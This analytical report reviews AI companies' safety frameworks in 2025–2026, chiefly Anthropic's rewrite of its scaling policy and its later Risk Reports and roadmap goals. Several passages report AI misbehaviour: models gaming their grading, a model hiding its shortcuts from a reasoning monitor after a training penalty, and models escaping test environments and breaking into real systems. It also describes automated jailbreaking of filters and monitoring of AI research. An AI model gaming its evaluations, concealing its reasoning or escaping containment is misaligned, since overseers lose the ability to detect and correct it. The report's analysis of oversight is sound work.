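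Google DeepMind issued its first warning about weapons with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer before answering. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company had not concluded that the model had reached the critical level, but released it with additional safeguards as a precaution.

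Anthropic and OpenAI had faced similar uncertainty that summer and treated their models as having crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind's rules do not require this. After an alert, the company must examine the model more closely and write a response plan, but it must produce a safety case only when the model reaches the critical level. A model that might be dangerous therefore gets whatever protection the plan includes. Deep Think did get extra protection, so this weakness in the rules may have done no harm in its case.

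Google DeepMind had already reported an alert about cyberattacks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it reported another for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. Two months later, in version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it might respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold if the risk was acceptable and the model was still far from the critical level. Such a change is reasonable if the threshold was set too low. But Google did not promise to announce it, so outsiders could not tell whether the change had corrected the threshold or suppressed valid alerts.

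Google was much more open about Gemini 4 Argon. It announced the model on 30 September 2026 and first gave it to vetted cybersecurity defenders, who could use it without the usual guardrails, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. It opened Argon to everyone on 13 October and published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) the same day. The report runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. It contains assessments against both the critical and the tracked levels, and sections on tests by outside organisations, resistance to jailbreaks, and whether the model deliberately underperformed.

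Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research from Argon, which was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. This finding would keep Argon below the level at which the company recommends SL3. The finding depends on Google's knowledge of its own research, and since version 3.0 the framework has given no number to compare it with.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. They also described a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for mentioning shortcuts, when the penalty was meant for taking them. The model openly discussed 61 percent fewer shortcuts, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention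 rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. This matters for the framework because Google DeepMind's main example of a safeguard against models that evade control is a monitor that reads their reasoning. Such a monitor would have missed many more of the shortcuts after the accident, and Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not normally penalise a model's written reasoning.

### The security level Google has reached

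Outsiders cannot tell from any of this how well Google protects its weights. The Argon report's chapter on safety and security mitigations has headings for training, filters, monitoring, AI control and trusted access, but none for preventing theft. In the framework, Google says it runs penetration tests, in which people try to break into its systems, and uses the results to improve its security. Outsiders would need those results to judge which attackers Google could stop.

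Even a full list of Google's controls might not show whether it meets the security levels it recommends, because the company aligns those levels with RAND's goals and principles rather than with the concrete measures RAND lists for each level. Google also expects its own measures to change substantially. It has long experience of defending its systems and may well exceed SL2+. But if it fell short of a recommended level, it could still comply with its framework by judging the lower level adequate, and it has not promised to tell the public if it does so.

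## Anthropic withdraws the promise to pause, February to July 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. In every earlier version, it had promised to stop training or releasing models that it could not protect well enough. Version 3.0 contains no such general promise. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it had introduced with Claude Opus 4 and promised new public reports on risk, but it no longer promised to wait for the stronger protections that later models would need.

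### What version 3.0 changed

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Equally good temporary measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable ones | No general duty to stop; delays only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
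| Security against state hackers | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI research; expected for those that help state weapons programs | Recommended to the whole industry, at about RAND's SL4 |
| Models that can do an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a written case on misaligned goals | Threshold dropped |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included in the weapons thresholds | Dropped |
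| Cyberattacks | Under study, without a threshold | Dropped |
| Sabotage by AI systems, mainly inside AI companies | No separate threshold | New threshold |

For each threshold in version 3.0, Anthropic lists the protections it plans to provide whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks every leading developer would need. It says of the industry-wide protections that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

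Anthropic's promises for itself can fall far short of what it recommends for the industry. Suppose a model could help a team of experts make a new biological weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak or steal the model, which would probably take security at about SL4. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. ASL-3 security does not aim to stop state hackers. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could therefore sell such a model without the security it believes the model needs.

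For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends protection even against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. In May 2025 it had excluded employees with access to the weights from the threats covered by its own security standard, and it did not promise to include them again. It plans instead to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour. This might detect a theft, but the plan does not include a promise to prevent one.

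At the lowest threshold, where a model can help amateurs with known weapons, the recommendation is weaker than Anthropic's own practice. It mentions precautions against "opportunistic theft", whereas ASL-3 security is meant to stop well-funded criminals and corporate spies.

Anthropic also stopped specifying controls for future levels and now asks developers for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. It acknowledged that developers may disagree about what counts as strong, and said independent bodies should ideally decide. Until such bodies exist, each company judges its own argument. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that a company can always convince itself a model is safe if the release matters enough, and that the policy no longer sets a requirement that a model must meet before release. The staff member responsible for the policy must still approve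 releases but has no fixed standard to apply.

### Risk Reports and outside review

In exchange, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, say whether its models have crossed a threshold and whether it is following its own recommendations, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because competitors' models are risky too, it must say so, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

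Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as ambitious but achievable rather than as "hard commitments". The company promises to grade its own progress publicly, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one goal almost three months early.

The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. If they do, reviewers with no financial interest in the company receive a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company said it was already running trial reviews that the policy did not require.

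### When Anthropic would still delay

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations:

- **It is clearly ahead.** Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
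- **Its competitors are all careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has, if Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, though this effort may not include delaying a model.

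Mowshowitz noticed that the appendix leaves out the case he considers most likely, in which Anthropic is level with a strong competitor that has weaker safeguards. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Both promises require firm evidence about competitors, so when Anthropic is unsure, usually neither will apply.

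Both promises also apply only to models that can automate AI research. Neither promise would require Anthropic to wait if a model could help design a pandemic weapon but could not do this research.

### Anthropic's three reasons

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it credited the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against bioweapons requests and with encouraging competitors to adopt similar ones. But the company gave three reasons for changing course.

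One reason was that test results had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case for action.

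This explains why the thresholds did not work as a public alarm, but it is a weak reason to drop the promise to pause. The old policy already dealt with uncertainty by requiring Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous if it could not rule the danger out. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic also cited slow government action. California, New York and the EU had begun requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, but serious discussion of safety had made little progress at the US federal level, where competitiveness and growth had become the priority.

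Lastly, Anthropic said that the higher levels of protection might be "outright impossible" for one company to provide alone. It cited as an example RAND's view that SL5 is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. However, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, says that the old policy's next security standard, ASL-4, corresponds to SL4. RAND's view of SL5 therefore does not show that Anthropic could not have met ASL-4, although the company had warned that the most advanced research models might need more protection. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

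All three reasons rest on a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a longer defence in his own name. He had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and he wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He said the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He said a voluntary pause by one company had never been a main aim.

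Karnofsky thought the policy had worked well against jailbreaks. Making a model hard to jailbreak takes cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and a public promise got them to cooperate. He was less sure about security, because the promise had concentrated effort on preventing theft of model weights, perhaps at the expense of many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect the company more broadly.

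He thought the promises for the next levels were harmful. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state hackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. The staff could bet on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive.

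The old rules also gave Anthropic's staff a strong incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed one of these thresholds, because concluding otherwise might force the company to stop work. Karnofsky had felt this pressure, though he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable judgment. He argued that under version 3.0, staff could report a high risk without setting off a crisis.

He did not expect a pause by Anthropic alone to do much good. He thought that while the evidence remained ambiguous, a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He accepted that pausing might be right in some future circumstances, but he did not believe anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a sound promise.

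His persuasive argument about incentives is also a serious criticism of voluntary policies in general. According to Mowshowitz, another critic concluded that self-regulation has failed if a company cannot trust itself to measure dangerous abilities when the answer would hurt the company. Removing the penalty may make the reports more honest, but they no longer oblige the company to stop.

Williams and Freund, who at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively, came to favour it on balance. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and argued that Anthropic could have promised more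 on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

### Was the promise always conditional?

Karnofsky said Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and that it had specifically allowed for less careful competitors. Both points are true, but they support the withdrawal less than they seem to.

Most readers took the promise as unconditional, with good reason. Version 2.2 opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Some Anthropic employees had told outsiders that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz wrote that people had made important decisions because of such promises. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

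The exception for competitors was in a footnote. The 2023 text allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, but version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate.

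By Anthropic's account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen in February 2026. It therefore removed the promise to pause rather than use the exception, which would have required a public warning. Karnofsky had considered keeping the old rules until Anthropic needed the exception. He rejected the idea because staff would have had to work under two incompatible plans and he expected that invoking the exception would alarm nobody.

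Anthropic's own rules allowed it to revise the policy and so withdraw the promise. The change was deliberate, since Karnofsky had been pushing for it for a year. But Anthropic had presented revision as a way to learn what safeguards should look like. If a company can also use revision to drop the duty to have adequate safeguards at all, then the promise only ever described what the company currently intended. Anthropic also recorded this revision less thoroughly than it had promised. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to record any differences in a change log, but the entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement for a summary.

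The timing further weakens the defence. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's job, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold. Crossing it would not have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and would only have had to write a case about misaligned goals. The thresholds that could have forced a pause were further off, but Anthropic's leaders thought they might be close. Karnofsky argued that it was better to make a principled change in advance than a desperate one at the last moment, and he thought that moment could come relatively soon.

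An early change is more honest, and it gives other people time to respond. It also means that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had ever prevented a release. This report classifies the outcome as "withdrawn". The withdrawal didn't remove existing safeguards from any model, but outsiders no longer have an assurance about later safeguards.

### How Anthropic reworded the thresholds

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times between April and July. Two of the revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research.

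| Version | A model crosses the threshold if |
|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | It could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one |
| 3.1, 2 April | Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five); or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, plausibly because of automation, and "could" accelerate further |
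| 3.4, 8 July | The first route is unchanged; in the second, progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and further acceleration must be "likely" |

In version 3.1, Anthropic added another way to cross the threshold, based on replacing staff, though a very demanding one. But it also ruled out a lenient reading of version 3.0, under which doubling researchers' productivity might have been enough. The threshold became harder to cross than under that reading, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of AI progress, which also depends on other things, such as computing power.

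Version 3.4 made the threshold even harder to reach. Suppose that effective compute grew ninefold a year at its fastest before AI helped much, and that without AI's help growth would since have slowed to fivefold a year. Version 3.1 would require two years' growth at the slower rate within one year, or 25-fold growth (5 × 5). Version 3.4 would require two years' growth at the faster rate within one year, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

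Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, overall progress may stay steady, with no particular reason to expect a dramatic acceleration. This is a sensible way to define self-improvement, but it makes the threshold a worse measure of how much a company relies on AI systems that might be misaligned to do its research. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which covers part of that danger. Because the self-improvement threshold also defines a "highly capable" model, the change also made it harder to trigger both promises to delay and the compulsory outside review.

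In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons:

- **The weapon can be less destructive.** In version 3.0 it had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, which makes the threshold easier to cross.
- **The model must do more.** Previously it had to "significantly help" a capable team. Now it must stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could do everything from designing the weapon to using it. This makes the threshold harder to cross.

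On balance, the threshold probably became harder to reach. A model that halved the time needed to design a weapon might well have counted as significant help under the old wording, but it would not meet the new wording if the team still needed a specialist to produce the weapon. Anthropic said the new wording tracks the threat more closely, which is plausible if scarce expertise is the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists both rewordings among the changes since the previous report.

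Less also depends on this threshold than on its counterpart in version 2.2, because Anthropic no longer ties it to ASL-4 protections.

### Other changes up to December 2026

Some other revisions strengthened oversight. Since version 3.2, on 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, though the review may be private. The trust has also had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction in the public report.

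Other changes weakened the policy. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic show the complete Risk Report to as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read it. Anthropic wanted to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew, but it had also been counting on employees to object if the public version left out too much. By version 3.4, Anthropic must include an unreleased model in a Risk Report only if the model poses greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A greater ability to help with weapons no longer counts, although someone could steal an unreleased model and use it to make a weapon.

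In version 3.1, Anthropic had also added that it remained free to pause in cases the policy did not cover, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The addition, which Anthropic described as a clarification, created no new duty.

Anthropic used that freedom in the autumn. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argued that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

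Anthropic chose to pause, though its policy did not require it to. Version 3.4 was still the current text when Anthropic updated its policy page two days later. The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes hold back a product without a prior promise, which is better than people might have expected from Karnofsky's argument. But the pause applies to general release, leaving open how far Anthropic will develop such models and use them internally. The policy also sets no standard that Anthropic must meet before ending the pause.

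## Anthropic's dated goals and the AI research threshold, February to December 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which gives target dates for its non-binding goals. No other AI company has published as clear a schedule for its safety work.

Anthropic thought it might need this work as soon as early 2027, when its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams that build AI. It expected to have met most of its goals by then. The goals can therefore be judged on whether Anthropic met its dates and whether those dates were early enough.

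### The twelve goals

Anthropic set eight goals in February, added two in April when it chose its experimental security projects, and added two more in October. This is how they stood at the update of 19 October 2026:

| Goal | First target date | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Met, as Anthropic reported on 2 April |
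| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March; no follow-on goal |
| Study a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed | Met |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Met, as Anthropic reported on 8 July |
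| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | One requirement loosened in July | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
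| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Widened in October to cover data centres and platforms | Open |
| Propose how governments can support evaluators inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Added in October | Open |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Added in October | Open |

Anthropic has closed seven of the twelve dated goals. It met five on time or at most about a week late. It postponed another and retired the seventh partly unmet. Two of the five it met were modest, requiring Anthropic only to choose some projects and write an internal report by 1 April.

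The red-teaming goal was harder, and Anthropic met it almost three months early. The company wanted an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that did at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bounty program. In February it had only "moderate confidence" that it could build one. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old versions of the roadmap, the company compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

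This evidence is strong for filters against biological weapons, but the comparison did not include filters against chemical weapons. The evidence also suggests that an attacker with a similar system might find a jailbreak in days, unless Anthropic noticed the attempts and banned the account first.

### The postponed goal and the retired one

The secure-environment project was meant to show how Anthropic would work under extreme security and how much productivity would be lost. It would simulate isolated networks on a very small scale, with limited remote connections and matching physical security. The first phase required only a list of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

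Ten days before the May deadline, Anthropic postponed this phase by four and a half months to put more people on general security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments, listed the controls it needed and begun using some of them. It had not focused on the physical security controls. The February roadmap had allowed about six months for each project to answer its main questions, and the new date fell within that period, so the delay was less serious than it looks. Anthropic also did more on software than the first phase required. But someone planning a secure site still needs to know what the physical protection involves, and new buildings and guarded rooms can take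 longer to arrange than software.

The other experimental project was a way to check that an answer came from a particular set of model weights, so that nobody could secretly alter or replace the model. Anthropic built a working prototype by the deadline.

The data-retention goal shows how a company can meet a goal without committing to the result. Some customers have "zero data retention" agreements, which make misuse harder for Anthropic to detect. Anthropic finished its report on this problem three days early, then decided in May not to set a dated goal for fixing it. The goal's detailed wording allowed this, although its summary had promised "new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals". Anthropic said a major project on retention was under way and did not need a public deadline. That may be true, but outsiders now have no date by which to expect the change.

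Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's published account of how it wants its models to behave. The goal had several parts, and Anthropic's own assessment was mixed:

- **Publication.** Anthropic kept the public text up to date. In July it had loosened this requirement, so that the 90 days for publishing a change now run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, not from the internal change itself.
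- **Checking the training data.** Anthropic checked a representative sample for conflicts with the Constitution, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped doing this routinely. A later check also found nothing.
- **Assessing the models.** Anthropic assessed its models' behaviour and used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in all its recent system cards.
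- **Testing the assessments.** Anthropic tried its methods on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

Anthropic retired the goal eighteen days after the target date, while it considered which alignment goals would be most useful. Stopping a check that finds nothing is reasonable if the other reviews are good. The unfinished testing is a bigger loss because it would have helped show whether those reviews and assessments can be trusted. In the terms used for the earlier promises, Anthropic narrowed this goal in July and withdrew the rest in October.

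Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals. It redacts the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, but gives the complete text to its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outsiders can compare the old and new wording of each goal, which is more than most companies allow, but they cannot inspect the prototypes or decide what counts as "broadly achieved".

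### What counts as automated research

Anthropic was preparing for its models to reach the automated-research threshold in its policy. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research.

For the second case to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve. It has to compare the new rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

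The second case concerns the speed of the whole research effort, so Anthropic can meet the threshold even if no single model could replace its researchers. It can also meet the threshold based on a forecast.

In the earlier example, doubling the rate of progress meant an 81-fold improvement in a year instead of a ninefold one. Suppose the ordinary ninefold gain comes from tripling both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient for an 81-fold gain, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

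In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) estimated how much more productive AI would have to make researchers for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive, the square of the speedup. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra put the necessary boost at perhaps tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about twelvefold.

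The agreement between those two figures is weak evidence, because the formula is very simple and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. The calculation is more useful for showing how heavily a company would depend on AI by the time it met the threshold.

### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. Citing recent cybersecurity incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one. It did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development in general.

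The report also contained an admission about older protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats with the models from May 2025 until April 2026. The finding that Anthropic delivered its ASL-3 filters on time therefore holds for customers, whose chats were filtered from the first day, but not for contractors, another large group of users. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, which lowers the risk somewhat.

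Anthropic disclosed many of these problems voluntarily. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the new reports. He found some of the disclosures alarming, but thought that a company publishing such reports would probably have mistakes at least as bad to disclose.

Anthropic said publicly that its leading indicators for automated research showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR read the private version and found that Anthropic was less certain there. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

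METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because the public wording placed Anthropic below its own threshold when the gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by 15 July.

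METR had also disagreed with Anthropic about the previous report. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response.

### How much faster Anthropic was moving

METR published a second, broader study on the same day. Anthropic had given it internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR does not accept payment for this work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

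The estimate is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many capability tests, the speedup was about 1.9 times when METR included unreleased Anthropic models. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

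Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

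Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since details of what speeds up AI research would help a rival. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions and to say how much it had left out. But readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central question of how much of the acceleration came from AI.

Cotra, who had not worked on the study or seen the redacted material, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable reading of the central estimate, but METR's range also includes a true speedup of 1.5, which would fall short of the threshold.

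### Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold

Anthropic announced its own conclusion to investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law required it to file a prospectus describing the risks to its business. It revised the prospectus's passage on automated research twice in about two weeks.

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
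| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The second version was Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the third, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

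The determination does not apply to Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model Anthropic had released. In that model's system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff. This is compatible with the determination, which concerns where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

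Anthropic was right to take its expectations into account. It told investors that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Tests show that models are improving faster only after the research behind those models is finished, so a company that waited for the results would get its warning late. METR's doubts about July suggest that Anthropic might have been late even though it considered its expectations.

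However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material it had redacted from METR's study.

Under the policy, the same threshold defines a "highly capable" model, so it affects outside review and the two promises to delay that depend on competitors. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

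### What was in place on 10 November

The following table compares the protections Anthropic planned or recommended for this threshold with what it had reported by then.

| Protection | Position on 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| ASL-3 filters and security | In place, after the gap for contractors |
| Red-teaming that outperforms the bounty program | In place since October |
| Policy proposals for governments | Published |
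| Risk Reports with outside review | August report published and reviewed by METR, with redactions |
| Experimental security projects | Prototypes built; matching physical security missing |
| Systematic alignment assessments | Running, but with less testing of the methods than planned |
| "Eyes on everything" | Not reported complete; due 1 January 2027 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | Not reported complete; due 1 January 2027 |
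| Stronger security across the company | Not reported complete; due 1 July 2027 |
| Security at about RAND's SL4, against most state operations | Recommended to the industry, but not promised by Anthropic |

Anthropic had not missed a date on any of the three unfinished goals. But the January dates left almost no margin, because they fell around the earliest time Anthropic thought the capability might arrive. About seven weeks before those dates, it announced that it had met the threshold. The security goal was always due well after early 2027.

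The unfinished "eyes on everything" system, in which AI searches the logs of development work, matters most here. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude does more of the company's research, Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes", which could become hard for people to understand and control. The monitoring is meant to prevent this, so the company needs it while automation is still increasing. Some of the system may already have been running, since an open goal can be nearly finished.

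Because Anthropic based its determination on future models, it could still finish the January goals before those models exist, though too late for the acceleration already under way. If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, it did so before finishing the new red-teaming system or the experimental security projects.

Under version 2.2 of the old policy, Anthropic needed at least ASL-4 security, or an equally good substitute, for a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. Without either, the company would have had to stop. Anthropic withdrew that rule in February and announced less than nine months later that it had met a similar threshold. The old threshold differed in that it applied to individual models and implied a roughly 1,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year. But Anthropic would at least have had to show that it was still below the old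 threshold, which would have been difficult by November.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced the pause in releases described earlier. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the pause gave Anthropic's researchers six more weeks to strengthen the safeguards, which would take them to about 11 January. Amodei wrote that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

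He gave two reasons. Anthropic's filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and the company needed better monitoring and controls in case a model took unauthorised actions, such as hacking. Models from Anthropic and several other companies had already escaped from test environments that summer, and some had broken into real systems.

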